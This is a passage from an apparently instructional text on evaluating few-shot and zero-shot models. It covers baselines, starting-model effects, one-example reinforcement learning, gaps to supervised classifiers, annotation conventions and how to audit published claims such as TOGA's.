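FewTrans, an image benchmark from Luo and colleagues, lets researchers compare the effect of the adaptation method with that of the starting model. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder as the starting model throughout and varied the adaptation method. Average accuracy over the ten datasets was 77.2% for a linear classifier on frozen features, 81.0% for full fine-tuning, and between 81.2% and 82.3% for seven more specialised methods. The margins of error are about ±1 point.

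In another experiment they kept the method fixed, using full fine-tuning, and changed the starting model.

| Starting model | Images in pretraining | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 68.9 |
| Five newer models | 1 million | 77.4 to 78.0 |
| BiT-R101 | 14 million | 79.5 |
| CLIP-base | 400 million, with captions | 82.7 |
| DINOv2-small | 142 million | 82.8 |
| DINOv2-base | 142 million | 85.3 |

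Scores vary by 16.4 points across starting models but by only 1.3 points across methods, excluding the linear classifier. ResNet-50, an old design, widens the first range, but the other starting models still span about eight points. Replacing CLIP's image network with DINOv2-base raises the score of plain fine-tuning from 81.0% to 85.3%, more than three times the gain from replacing plain fine-tuning with the best specialised method. Researchers who introduce a new method together with a new starting model could easily credit the method with gains that come from the model.

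Size and pretraining both seem to matter. DINOv2-base beats DINOv2-small by 2.5 points with the same pretraining images. DINOv2-small beats the best of the five newer models by almost five points, although it is the smaller network. It was pretrained on over a hundred times as many images, but the training recipe was also different, so the extra images may not explain the whole gap.

The best starting model also depends on the task. DINOv2-base did better than CLIP at classifying types of fungi (74.9% to 54.8%), but CLIP did better on types of aircraft (78.8% to 70.3%). CLIP relies on class names, and the Latin names of fungi were probably rare in its pretraining data. Its score on fungi rose to 58.9% when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned only its image network and ignored the names.

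Because every method was tested on the same tasks, it is better to look at the differences between methods than at their margins of ±1, which make them look indistinguishable. The best specialised method, TSA, beats full fine-tuning on eight of the ten datasets, and by 1.3 points on average across all ten. More than a third of that average comes from the fungi dataset. Treating each dataset's difference as one observation gives a lead of 1.3 ± 1.3, which is borderline evidence that TSA would also beat full fine-tuning on new datasets.

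Luo and colleagues ran paired tests only between full fine-tuning and LoRA. All four significant differences favoured LoRA, but they call its average lead of 0.85 points negligible because it is small compared with the variation between tasks. That variation is a poor guide to whether the lead matters in practice, since tasks differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the method, and a user with one task might still welcome an extra point.

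The paired tests contradict the paper's later claim that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms methods such as LoRA. So do the main results for image-only methods, where full fine-tuning scored lower than every method except the linear classifier. However, the paired tests seem to come from a different experiment, because full fine-tuning scores 69% on satellite photographs there and 88% in the main results. The gap of 0.85 points may therefore not apply to the main comparison, where LoRA leads by only 0.2. Full fine-tuning is a good baseline on this benchmark, but LoRA is at least as accurate and takes less than half as long to run.

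### Learning from one example

Underestimating the starting model's performance can inflate a result as much as comparing against a weak baseline can. Reinforcement learning on a single example is a recent case. The model writes many answers to a question, a program checks each final answer against the label, which is the correct final answer, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely.

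Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

Wang and colleagues ran several controls that make doubling a model's score with one label less extraordinary. The table gives MATH500 scores for two model sizes. The one-example rows all use the same problem, about wind pressure on a sail, with which the smaller model scored slightly below its best result.

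| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, measured by Wang and colleagues | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| Four standard examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 59.2 |
| The one example in the prompt | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for any readable answer | 65.4 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right answer | 72.8 | 79.2 |

In the fourth row, the program rewarded the model whenever it found a final answer in the output, right or wrong. This training used no labels and still produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points the smaller model gained. The starting model often failed to present an answer properly, and on about 40% of the problems it ended by repeating itself. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixing the format. Rewarding the right answer added the other 7.4 points, which is still a large gain from one label.

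For the larger model, putting the example in the prompt with a solution the model had written itself achieved 24.4 of the 28.2 points without any training. It beat reinforcement learning on three of the six mathematics benchmarks. The standard examples did much worse, so a study that used only those as its in-context baseline would have made the training look far more valuable.

The control weakens the case for one-example training even more in a model from another family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on one labelled example raised its score from 40.8% to 45.8%. Brief training that only encouraged more varied answers, with no reward and so no label, raised it from 40.8% to 47.8%. These results give no reason to think that the one label helped this model.

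Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) later measured the starting models again in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They gave each model a suitable prompt format and sampling settings, and averaged over several runs. The smaller Qwen model scored 51.7% on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs, and the larger one scored 64.3%. With these scores as the baselines, the gains from the sail problem fall from 36.8 to 21.1 points for the smaller model and from 28.2 to 14.9 points for the larger.

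These smaller gains are only estimates, because Hochlehnert and colleagues didn't retest the models trained on one example. Better evaluation settings might raise those models' scores as well. The researchers did retest other models trained from the same two Qwen models with reinforcement learning on larger datasets. The best of these scored 73.5% and 79.4%, so gains can still be large when the original and trained models are measured with the same procedure. Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions scored slightly higher, at 74.7% and 82.9%.

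Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one-example study, and found that most of them gave starting scores, measured before training, well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases the trained model scored lower than a properly measured starting model. The reported scores of the one-example models, however, are well above the corrected starting scores.

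Another of the seven papers tried rewards that carried no information about the answer. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 24.4 for one labelled example and 28.8 for correct rewards on the full dataset. Uninformative rewards often gave other model families no improvement. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute conflicting conclusions of this kind to how well a model is already aligned with the task.

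The result also depended on more than one label. Wang and colleagues found the sail problem by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied, and they chose when to stop by looking at test scores. The ranking may not have mattered much, since many other problems worked nearly as well, but the compute did. The model wrote 1,024 answers per training step, and its best average score came after 1,540 steps, or about 1.6 million attempts at a single problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves no computation.

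*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem also improves a model's answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and does so more than training on larger datasets. The two most informative baselines for this claim take little compute. One puts the same problem in the prompt, and the other repeats the training but rewards only the format of the answer.

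## What a gap to a fully supervised model means

A model trained on a full training set usually outscores one given few or no labels, but part of its lead may not matter to someone choosing between them. Besides the task, the model learns the annotators' habits, how common each class is, and the quirks of one collection of texts or pictures. The test set nearly always comes from the same collection, so all of this raises the supervised model's score, including what wouldn't help on other data.

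In this invented example, a bank's classifier has learned from 20,000 labelled messages.

| What the labels teach | Example | Does the bank need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task | "I never made this payment" is a fraud report | Yes |
| An annotation convention | Annotators send every lost card to the fraud desk, because bank policy requires it | Yes, until the policy changes |
| Class frequencies | Only 4% of messages are about fraud, so a doubtful message probably isn't | Yes, if future messages have the same mix |
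| A dataset-specific cue | Most fraud reports came through a web form that adds a reference number | No, because the cue disappears with the form |
| Label errors | One annotator filed questions about exchange rates under cards by mistake | No |

A language model given no labels can infer most of the first row from the desk names, but it can't apply the rule about lost cards unless the prompt includes it.

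### Replacing the predictors in published papers

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) measured the gap using other researchers' evaluations. They took 24 language-processing papers from 2024 to 2026 and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, the zero-shot classifier that Iqbal and colleagues also tested. They kept each paper's metric and label definitions and, as far as possible, its test data. One paper had no comparable test set, which left 46 test sets from 23 papers.

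Jev's point estimate was higher than that of the paper's method, or at most 0.5 points lower, on 12 of the 46 test sets. Significance tests against the published scores, however, put Jev above the paper's method on only 8 test sets and below it on 30, and 8 were inconclusive. The tests could not show that the two scores were within a point of each other on any test set.

The two counts are consistent. Jev's score equalled or exceeded the published one in all 12 matches, of which 8 are clear wins and 4 are inconclusive. Of the 34 shortfalls, 30 are too large for the choice of test items to explain. No tie could be proven, mostly because the test sets are too small. On SDPRA, which has 2,789 computer-science abstracts, Jev led by 0.6 points, but the 90% margin on its accuracy is about ±0.9, so the true lead could easily be more than a point.

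Training on the paper's own labels made a much bigger difference. Jev matched or beat all eight published methods that had not learned from those labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had. Two of those four used 5-shot or 50-shot training. The other two were trained on a full training set, and Jev tied one and led the other by 0.6 points, on SDPRA.

XSTest is a safety test set that measures whether chat models refuse harmless requests. Scoring it requires a judge to sort the models' replies into compliance, refusal and partial refusal. Jev judged 87.0% of 2,250 replies correctly, compared with 80.4% for the published method, which was also a prompted language model. Jev's lead therefore doesn't show how it would compare with a judge trained for this task.

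The counts of 12 of 46 and 4 of 38 are not success rates for text classification in general, because Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and included 15 that they expected to be hard. Seven of the 12 matches also come from two papers.

### How much of the gap 500 labels close

Closing a large gap to a fully supervised model doesn't necessarily take a full training set. Šuppa and Kopčan chose 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short and gave several methods the same 500 training labels. Each task also had a validation set of 376 to 1,000 labels, bringing the total to between 876 and 1,500.

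One of the methods improves Jev's questions without changing its weights:

1. A language model writes many versions of the question from the task's definition.
2. Jev answers each version for 400 labelled examples, giving a probability for every option.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict the right label from those probabilities, and cross-validation scores each version.
4. The language model sees the best questions and the worst mistakes, then proposes 20 new versions. This repeats for four rounds.
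5. The validation set decides which question, or combination of questions, to keep.

The table shows how much of the gap between Jev's zero-shot score and the published score each method closed, as a median share. In the last column, a result is a match if it is at most 0.5 points short.

| Method | Median share closed | Tasks on which it matched the published score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, with a correction for each class | 23% | 0 of 13 |
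| Jev, with optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder, usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The difference between 72% and 59% is not reliable, because the 95% interval for the optimised questions runs from 41% to 97%. Excluding one dataset on which fine-tuning was unstable, the optimised questions and the encoders scored within two points of each other on average. LoRA's advantage over the optimised questions is clearer, averaging 3.7 points with an interval from 2.6 to 5.1.

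Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on eight of the 13 tasks, including those tasks' test data, which could have inflated its results. They then ran the finished search on the other five, which were chosen by a fixed rule. The median was again 72%, though individual tasks ranged from 33% to 106%.

The 97% does not show that 500 labels are as good as a full training set. Some of the success may come from the starting model, since Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, far more than encoders such as RoBERTa-large. Nobody trained it on the full datasets, where it might have scored well above the published methods. The 97% is also a median, and some results were weaker. On INLI, which asks whether one statement implies another, LoRA reached 85.9% against a published 92.4%, closing only about 58% of the gap.

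On LifeTox, the other safety test set, a modest number of labels closed most of the gap. The task is to decide whether a reply to a request for life advice is safe. One reply labelled unsafe suggests copying and pasting an article to get round a newspaper's paywall, which many people would not call unsafe. Jev scored 78.4 with no labels, and the published classifier scored 96.5. With 500 training labels and a validation set, the optimised questions averaged 93.1, a fine-tuned encoder scored 94.4 and LoRA scored 96.4. A team facing that 18-point gap should try labelling about a thousand replies before paying for a full training set. It should also check how many unsafe replies are classified as safe, since these scores don't show that.

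### Testing the convention explanation

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of Jev's 34 shortfalls. The most common cause was an annotation convention, on 18 test sets. Four others had very large or opaque label lists, one needed finer probabilities than Jev provides, and 11 had other or unclear causes.

For example, the annotators of one dataset of hateful posts used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense to 85 test posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150.

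The count of 18 is uncertain. A language model drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them, changing seven of the 34. Three of the 18, including LifeTox, have a low confidence rating. Three rival models also fell short on every convention test set they ran on. This makes it less likely that the gaps come from a quirk of Jev, but they could come from any weakness that prompted models share.

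If missing conventions cause the errors, stating them should remove many of the errors. Šuppa and Kopčan found 65 sentences that state a convention in 20 of the optimised question sets and added them to the original questions. With a correction for each class in both versions, the sentences raised the score by 2.5 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The full optimised questions had added 14.4 points. Deleting the sentences from the optimised questions lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which was not significant, and the effect was not clearly different from that of deleting the same amount of other text.

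The benefit was also concentrated, with only 6 of the 20 question sets improving significantly. On EZ-STANCE, which asks whether a tweet supports a claim, two of the three sets of sentences added more than nine points.

Conventions may matter less than the list of causes suggests, and the labels may mainly help in other ways, such as fitting the logistic regression. The test can't settle this, because it covers only conventions that a language model managed to put into words, and annotators may follow many that are hard to state. Even a written rule can be hard to apply. On TB-Dense, where the model orders pairs of events from news stories, Jev scored only 54 even though the original question quoted the annotators' rule for calling a pair "vague". Missing conventions probably cause some of the errors, but nobody has shown that they cause most of them.

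Some of the other evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, fine-tuned models lead on topic classification, but a language model appears to have written their training labels. Their lead therefore can't come from unwritten habits of human annotators, and may only show that the labeling model was good.

### Attacks of unknown type

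Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, provides a clearer case by comparing fine-tuned and prompted models on the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts incidents into nine attack types. The fine-tuned models learned from incidents before 2017, and Meher tested all the models on 2,000 later ones. One type, "Unknown", is a residual category for incidents that lack the distinguishing features of the others.

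The table compares the F1 scores of ConfliBERT, the best fine-tuned model, with those of the best prompted model. The last row is calculated from Meher's scores for the other eight types.

| Attack type | ConfliBERT | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Macro-F1, all nine types | 0.708 | 0.602 |
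| Macro-F1 without "Unknown" | 0.715 | 0.671 |

Leaving out the "Unknown" class shrinks the gap in macro-F1 from 10.6 points to 4.4. These figures are imprecise because the sample contains only 8 hijackings and 12 barricade incidents, but all six prompted models did poorly on "Unknown". They scored between 0.03 and 0.17 on it, while the three fine-tuned models scored between 0.49 and 0.65.

Meher calls the test zero-shot, but the prompt in the appendix contains five labelled examples and tells the model to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions. None of the examples is an "Unknown" incident, though, so the models never saw how the database's coders applied the category. Adding a few "Unknown" examples to the prompt would be an easy way to test whether the models could learn it.

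This part of the gap matters to a researcher who is extending the database and needs to apply the same boundaries as its coders. A researcher who only wants to count bombings can use the prompted model with almost no loss.

### Class frequencies and wrong labels

Knowledge of class frequencies is probably the easiest part of a supervised model's advantage to copy. On MATRES, another dataset about the order of events, correcting Jev's bias towards or against each class raised its score from 72.3 to 79.7, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the published method. The same kind of correction made no difference on a dataset of hateful posts.

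If the bank knows how common each class is, it can make a similar adjustment without any labelled messages. For two classes, the formula is

new odds = old odds × (odds of the class in the new data ÷ odds of the class in the old data)

where the odds are the probability of the class divided by the probability of the alternative. Suppose a classifier learned from data with 4% fraud and gives a message a 30% chance of being fraud. If fraud rises to 12% of messages, the new odds are 0.43 × (0.136 ÷ 0.042), or about 1.4, which is a probability of 58%. The message now goes to the fraud desk. The formula assumes that fraud reports and other messages still read as they did before.

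Learned frequencies can also go out of date. In Meher's data, bombings made up 47% of attack labels before 2017 and 36% afterwards, while "Unknown" rose from 4% to 11%. A model that relied on the old frequencies would predict too many bombings.

Wrong labels can inflate the supervised score too, because a trained model may learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes new labels for the test images of 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The new labels removed almost half of the gap between supervised models and the best multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

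In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), relabelling raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 5.1 points and Qwen3-VL by 6.1, but the two strongest supervised models gained only 0.7 and 0.05. The supervised models had presumably been getting credit for some answers that matched a wrong or incomplete label, which doesn't help a user who wants to know what is in a picture.

### CLIP against two supervised classifiers

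The gap also depends on which supervised model is used for comparison. In 2021, CLIP's developers compared the model's zero-shot accuracy on 27 image datasets with that of a logistic regression classifier trained on all of each dataset's labels. The classifier used features from ResNet-50, an older and weaker network. CLIP was more accurate on 16 of the 27 datasets, including ImageNet. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher on car models and dishes of food, and more than 10 points lower on flowers and aircraft.

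A classifier of the same kind, trained on CLIP's own features, beat zero-shot CLIP by 10 to 25 percentage points on most datasets. Zero-shot CLIP came within three points on only five datasets, and on all five both classifiers were more than 90% accurate.

The comparison on CLIP's own features is much better evidence about the value of labels because it holds the features fixed. A reader who saw only the win over ResNet-50 might conclude that labelling is no longer worthwhile, even though full labelling would considerably raise CLIP's own accuracy on most of the datasets.

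### Testing on data from another source

A supervised model's lead can shrink or disappear when the test data come from a different source than its training data. CLIP's developers trained a classifier on CLIP's features with all of ImageNet's labels, then tested it on other datasets that show the same kinds of object. The table gives the classifier's accuracy minus zero-shot CLIP's, in percentage points.

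| Test images | Change after training on ImageNet's labels |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 |

Accuracy also rose noticeably on ImageNetV2, which closely copied ImageNet's collection procedure, but barely changed on two sets of video frames. Average accuracy across all seven other collections fell slightly. Training on the labels had mostly helped the classifier with pictures collected the way ImageNet's were.

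Newer models show a similar pattern, although these comparisons don't hold the network fixed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, accuracy on stylised depictions of objects dropped by 1.3 to 2.3 points for multimodal language models, compared with 7.3 for DINOv3 and 9.8 for EffNetV2, which the paper groups with the supervised models.

The best recent evidence on text comes from Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues' *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026). They used ten datasets of social-media posts in five languages, with each post labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned two small multilingual models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on each dataset separately and tested every classifier on all the datasets. XLM-EMO had already been trained on two of the ten, so its averages cover the other eight. The table gives average macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

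| Classifier | With tabularisai, ten datasets | With XLM-EMO, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the target dataset | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned on another dataset | 55.3 | 59.6 |
| Public version, no further training | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Jev, on the same datasets | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Jev trails the models fine-tuned on the target dataset by about a point, but it leads those fine-tuned on another dataset by 15.5 and 8.3 points. Fine-tuning XLM-EMO on another dataset gave a lower score than using the public version unchanged. Someone who downloads an emotion classifier trained on other people's data cannot count on getting the score in its documentation on their own data.

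Piccolo and colleagues also estimated how Jev would compare with the other models on an eleventh dataset. Jev would probably still lead the transferred tabularisai models on average. Its lead over the transferred XLM-EMO models is less certain, and the plausible range on a new dataset runs from 13 points behind to 29 ahead. Against a model fine-tuned on the new dataset, Jev could be anywhere from 22 points behind to 20 ahead.

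The gap varies widely across the datasets. On BRIGHTER, with 1,388 German training posts, Jev scored 84.5 and the fine-tuned tabularisai model 71.2. On GoEmotions, with 24,802 English training posts, Jev scored 59.8 and the fine-tuned model 77.8. No system without GoEmotions labels scored above 66 there, including emotion models trained on other data. This suggests that GoEmotions has its own conventions or cues, but it also has by far the largest training set, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

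A shared origin seems to matter more than a shared language for transfer between datasets. The best substitute for a dataset's own training data was often the same collection in another language, such as French Facebook posts for German ones. This fits the idea that fine-tuned models learn how a collection's texts were gathered and labeled, as well as how people express anger or joy.

### When the supervised score is a fair target

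Researchers disagree about whether these comparisons are fair. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, treat the supervised score as the one to beat. They found that small fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-4 and Claude Opus on all four of their text-classification tasks, and concluded that a model's size can't replace training data from the application. The models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Users who can label their own data could train a supervised model, so the gap is the performance they give up by not labelling.

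An objection to this comparison is that the supervised score rewards familiarity with one dataset. Piccolo and colleagues call a model fine-tuned on the target dataset the most demanding comparison for a zero-shot system, because it was trained on texts from the same source, labelled under the same guidelines. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* goes further and attributes much of the weakness that earlier studies found in multimodal models to faulty labels.

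Bucher and Martini are right about a bank that labels its own inbox, follows its own policy and expects similar messages next year. The bank needs its classifier to learn those conventions and class frequencies, so it would be odd to call them an unfair advantage. The objection that they are unfair is stronger when a public benchmark is used in place of the user's data, because the user's texts and annotators will be different. It also applies when somebody uses the gap to argue that prompted models can't do a task at all.

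If the bank later redefines fraud, the classifier needs new labels, while the language model needs only a new sentence in its prompt.

A few extra tests can show which case applies. In this invented example, the bank takes the class frequencies from its records and the conventions from its policy handbook, so neither step uses labelled messages. It then tests both models on 1,000 messages from a new phone app, labelled under the same policy.

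| Test | Language model | Classifier trained on 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 78 | 86 |
| Old test set, with class frequencies added | 80 | 86 |
| Old test set, with conventions added too | 82 | 86 |
| Messages from the new app | 81 | 80 |

Half of the original eight-point gap disappears without any training, and on the new app the models are about equal. If most customers will keep using the old channel, the classifier still has a four-point advantage. If they are moving to the app, the bank would do better to label some app messages than to add more from the old channel to the 20,000 it already has.

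## Writing up the result and auditing someone else's

Readers of a few-shot result should be able to tell how many labels it took, what the starting model could already do, and how much the score might change with different training examples. In this invented study, a forum sorts reported posts into four classes: acceptable, spam, harassment and threats. The classes are about equally common, so nobody has to search for rare ones. A language model classifies 62% of the posts correctly without any labels. After fine-tuning on 16 labelled posts per class, with another 16 per class for choosing the settings, it classifies 74% correctly.

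### The results table

The forum also runs three baselines and tests every model on the same 5,000 posts.

| Model | Training labels | Validation labels | Other data used | Samples drawn | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no labels | 0 | 0 | None | – | 62 ± 1 |
| Starting model, settings chosen on validation labels | 64 | 64 | None | 10 | 74 ± 4 |
| Starting model, preset settings | 128 | 0 | Two public datasets, for the settings | 10 | 75 ± 3 |
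| Small encoder, preset settings | 128 | 0 | Two public datasets, for the settings | 10 | 66 ± 5 |
| Starting model, preset settings | 20,000 | 0 | Two public datasets, for the settings | 1 | 86 ± 1 |

A note under the table should explain which sources of variation the 95% intervals reflect. In the first and last rows, they reflect only the choice of test posts, because there is a single model to test. In the other three, they also reflect the choice of training sample. The full label ledger can go in an appendix.

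In the third row, training on all 128 labels with preset settings did just as well as holding some out to choose the settings, so another forum could skip the search. Researchers are most tempted to leave this row out, but without it readers would assume that the validation labels were useful.

By the scores in the table, the 128 labels closed (74 − 62) ÷ (86 − 62), or 50%, of the gap between zero-shot and fully supervised performance. At the ends of the few-shot score's interval, 70 and 78, the share would be 33% and 67%. The full training set is 20,000 ÷ 128, or about 156, times as large as the label budget. Forgetting to count the validation labels in that budget would raise the ratio to about 312.

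### Claims the scores support, and claims they don't

The table supports these three claims:

- **"With 128 labels, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% (95% interval 70 to 78)."** The count includes every label, and the whole interval is far above the zero-shot score.
- **"The 128 labels closed about half of the gap to full supervision."** All three scores come from the same starting model and the same test posts. The range of 33% to 67% belongs beside the claim.
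- **"With the same 128 labels and preset settings, the language model beat the small encoder."** The lead is 9 points, with a margin of about 6 even if the two intervals are independent. This doesn't show why the language model won, since the two models differ in both size and pretraining.

It doesn't support these:

- **"Few-shot fine-tuning matches supervised learning."** It is 12 points behind the same model trained on 20,000 labels. It did beat the encoder, which is also a supervised model, but one with only 128 labels.
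- **"The model reaches 74% with 16 labels per class."** It used 32 per class, half of them to choose settings.
- **"Our method needs 156 times fewer labels."** The two label counts produced different scores, 74% and 86%.

A saving in labels only makes sense at equal scores, so the last claim is misleading, though its correct arithmetic makes it the most tempting. Plain fine-tuning scored 75% with 128 labels, so the method that searches for settings saves almost no labels at that accuracy. A forum that needs 86% can't get it from 128 labels, and without a shot-count curve nobody knows whether it would take 5,000 labels or all 20,000.

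An abstract might report the result this way: "On 5,000 posts, the model scored 62% with no labels and 74% (70 to 78) with 128 labels, half of which we used to choose settings. Training on all 128 with preset settings gave 75%, and training on 20,000 gave 86%." A reader can use these figures to decide how much to label, though they are less exciting than "156 times fewer labels".

### A copied score or a small test set

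Suppose the forum's researchers had copied the 86% from another paper instead of training the model themselves. The other paper may have used a different starting model, different test posts or a different definition of harassment, and any of these could account for several points. The researchers should then leave out the share of the gap closed and write: "Our model scored 74%. The best published result, from a different model trained on 20,000 labels and tested on other posts, is 86%." They can still report the rise from 62% to 74%, which doesn't depend on the 86%. Fully supervised training takes only one run here, so it is usually worth doing.

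A test set of only 200 posts would weaken nearly every claim. The margins would grow to about ±7 for the zero-shot score, ±7 for the few-shot score and ±5 for the fully supervised one. Paired comparisons help a little:

| Comparison | With 200 test posts | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 128 labels against none | 12 ± 8, if the models disagree on 30% of posts | "The labels improved accuracy, by an uncertain amount" |
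| Language model against encoder | 9 ± 9, if they disagree on 25% of posts | "The language model scored higher, but the difference could be chance" |
| Share of the gap closed | Roughly 20% to 80% | "The labels closed part of the gap" |

Drawing more training samples wouldn't fix this. The forum would do better to label more test posts.

### Questions to ask of a published claim

The same considerations, rephrased as questions, can be used to audit someone else's result. Their order matters because a bad answer early on can make the later questions irrelevant. For example, a narrow confidence interval doesn't make a comparison between two different starting models fair.

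| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the claim? | "Matches" or "state of the art", with no dataset, metric or number of labels |
| 2. What had the model already seen? | "Zero-shot" with no mention of whether the classes, the dataset or the task were new |
| 3. How many labels did the result take in total? | A validation set that isn't in the shot count |
| 4. Did test labels influence any choice? | The same images for choosing settings and for the final score |
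| 5. Do the rivals use the same starting model? | The unadapted model has different scores in two tables |
| 6. Is there a simple baseline, and is it well trained? | No plain fine-tuning or linear classifier, or a baseline that scores below its own published result |
| 7. How many training samples are there, and what do the intervals cover? | Averages without intervals, or several seeds on one sample |
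| 8. Where does the fully supervised score come from? | A number copied from a paper with another model or test set |
| 9. Does the conclusion go further than the scores? | A ratio of labels at unequal scores, or an average that hides the datasets where the method lost |

Questions 4 and 6 cover problems that are common in research on CLIP. Li and colleagues point out that the original Tip-Adapter work tuned two of the method's settings on the test set. They also studied classifiers that blend CLIP's text description of each class with the average of its labelled images. Even when they used the test labels to choose the blend's proportions, two linear classifiers that needed no validation labels beat it by 1.5 and 1.9 points on average. A paper that compared only blending methods would miss this, however carefully it tuned them.

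### Auditing TOGA

Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026) introduced TOGA, a way of training Tip-Adapter-F, in *Training-Only Heterogeneous Image-Patch-Text Graph Supervision for Advancing Few-Shot Learning Adapters*. Tip-Adapter-F stores the features of the labelled images and classifies a new image partly by its similarity to them. TOGA adds a larger network that relates patches of each image to the class names. This network is used only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary Tip-Adapter-F.

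The claim (question 1) is that TOGA sets a new state of the art "across all 11 benchmarks and shot settings", from 1 to 16 labelled images per class.

The biggest problem comes under question 5. TOGA's main results use ViT-B/16, one of CLIP's stronger image networks, but the rivals in the same table almost certainly use the weaker ResNet-50. That table lists unadapted CLIP at 60.3% on ImageNet, which matches the score Ye and colleagues list for ResNet-50, while the supplement gives 66.7%. Ye and colleagues also collected published ViT-B/16 scores for the same 11 datasets, which allow a fairer comparison. The table below gives average accuracy in per cent.

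| Method | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGA | 72.2 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.3 |
| Tip-Adapter-F, as in TOGA's main table | 64.6 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Tip-Adapter-F with ViT-B/16 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 75.6 | 78.3 | 80.7 |
| CLIP-LoRA with ViT-B/16 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 83.0 |

TOGA's lead over Tip-Adapter-F shrinks from 6.6–8.4 points to 1.3–2.3. CLIP-LoRA, a 2024 method that applies LoRA to CLIP, has a higher average than TOGA at every shot count except 4. The published scores come from different protocols, so gaps of half a point don't establish which method is better. But these gaps are enough to reject a claim that TOGA is best everywhere, and so are the supplement's own results. On EuroSAT with 16 images per class, for instance, MaPLe scores 92.3% and TOGA 89.4%.

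The supplement also includes a rerun of Tip-Adapter-F on ViT-B/16, which is the right comparison. With eight images per class, TOGA leads it by 2.3 points on average over ten datasets. With one image per class, the lead is 5.8 points, but question 6 gives a reason to doubt it. The rerun averages only 66.7% on the ten datasets, against a published 70.9% on all 11, and no score on the eleventh could account for the difference. On flowers, the rerun scores below unadapted CLIP (69.7% against 71.4%). Some of the 5.8-point lead therefore probably comes from a poorly trained baseline.

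The other questions reveal smaller problems. Mohammad and colleagues tuned five settings on validation labels, but they mention official validation splits in one place and a "few-shot validation set" of unstated size in another, so a reader can't work out the label budget. They say they avoided tuning on the test set, but their comparisons of different designs include the same scores as the main results, so they at least saw test scores for the alternatives. They average three runs and give no intervals, although TOGA's lead over PLOT++, a prompt-learning method, is only 0.2 points at 16 shots.

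A narrower claim would pass the audit: "With ViT-B/16 and eight labelled images per class, TOGA averaged 80.8% on ten datasets, compared with 78.5% for our rerun of Tip-Adapter-F, with no extra computation when classifying." That result is useful, but it still needs a confidence interval and the total number of labels used.

### FLEX and RAFT

Two groups tried to build such checks into benchmarks so that readers wouldn't have to audit every paper. *FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) set rules for few-shot tests of language models and released a benchmark that follows them. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collected 11 text-classification tasks that people wanted done for their own sake, such as finding reports of side effects in medical papers.

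| | FLEX | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 1 to 5 per class, varying between classes, plus tests with none | 50 per task, drawn at random |
| Validation labels | None for the test tasks | None |
| Unlabelled examples of the task | Forbidden | Allowed, including the test set |
| Training samples | 90 small tasks per dataset and setting | One per task |
| Reporting | Mean, interval, standard deviation and, on request, individual predictions | Macro-F1 for each task, and the average |

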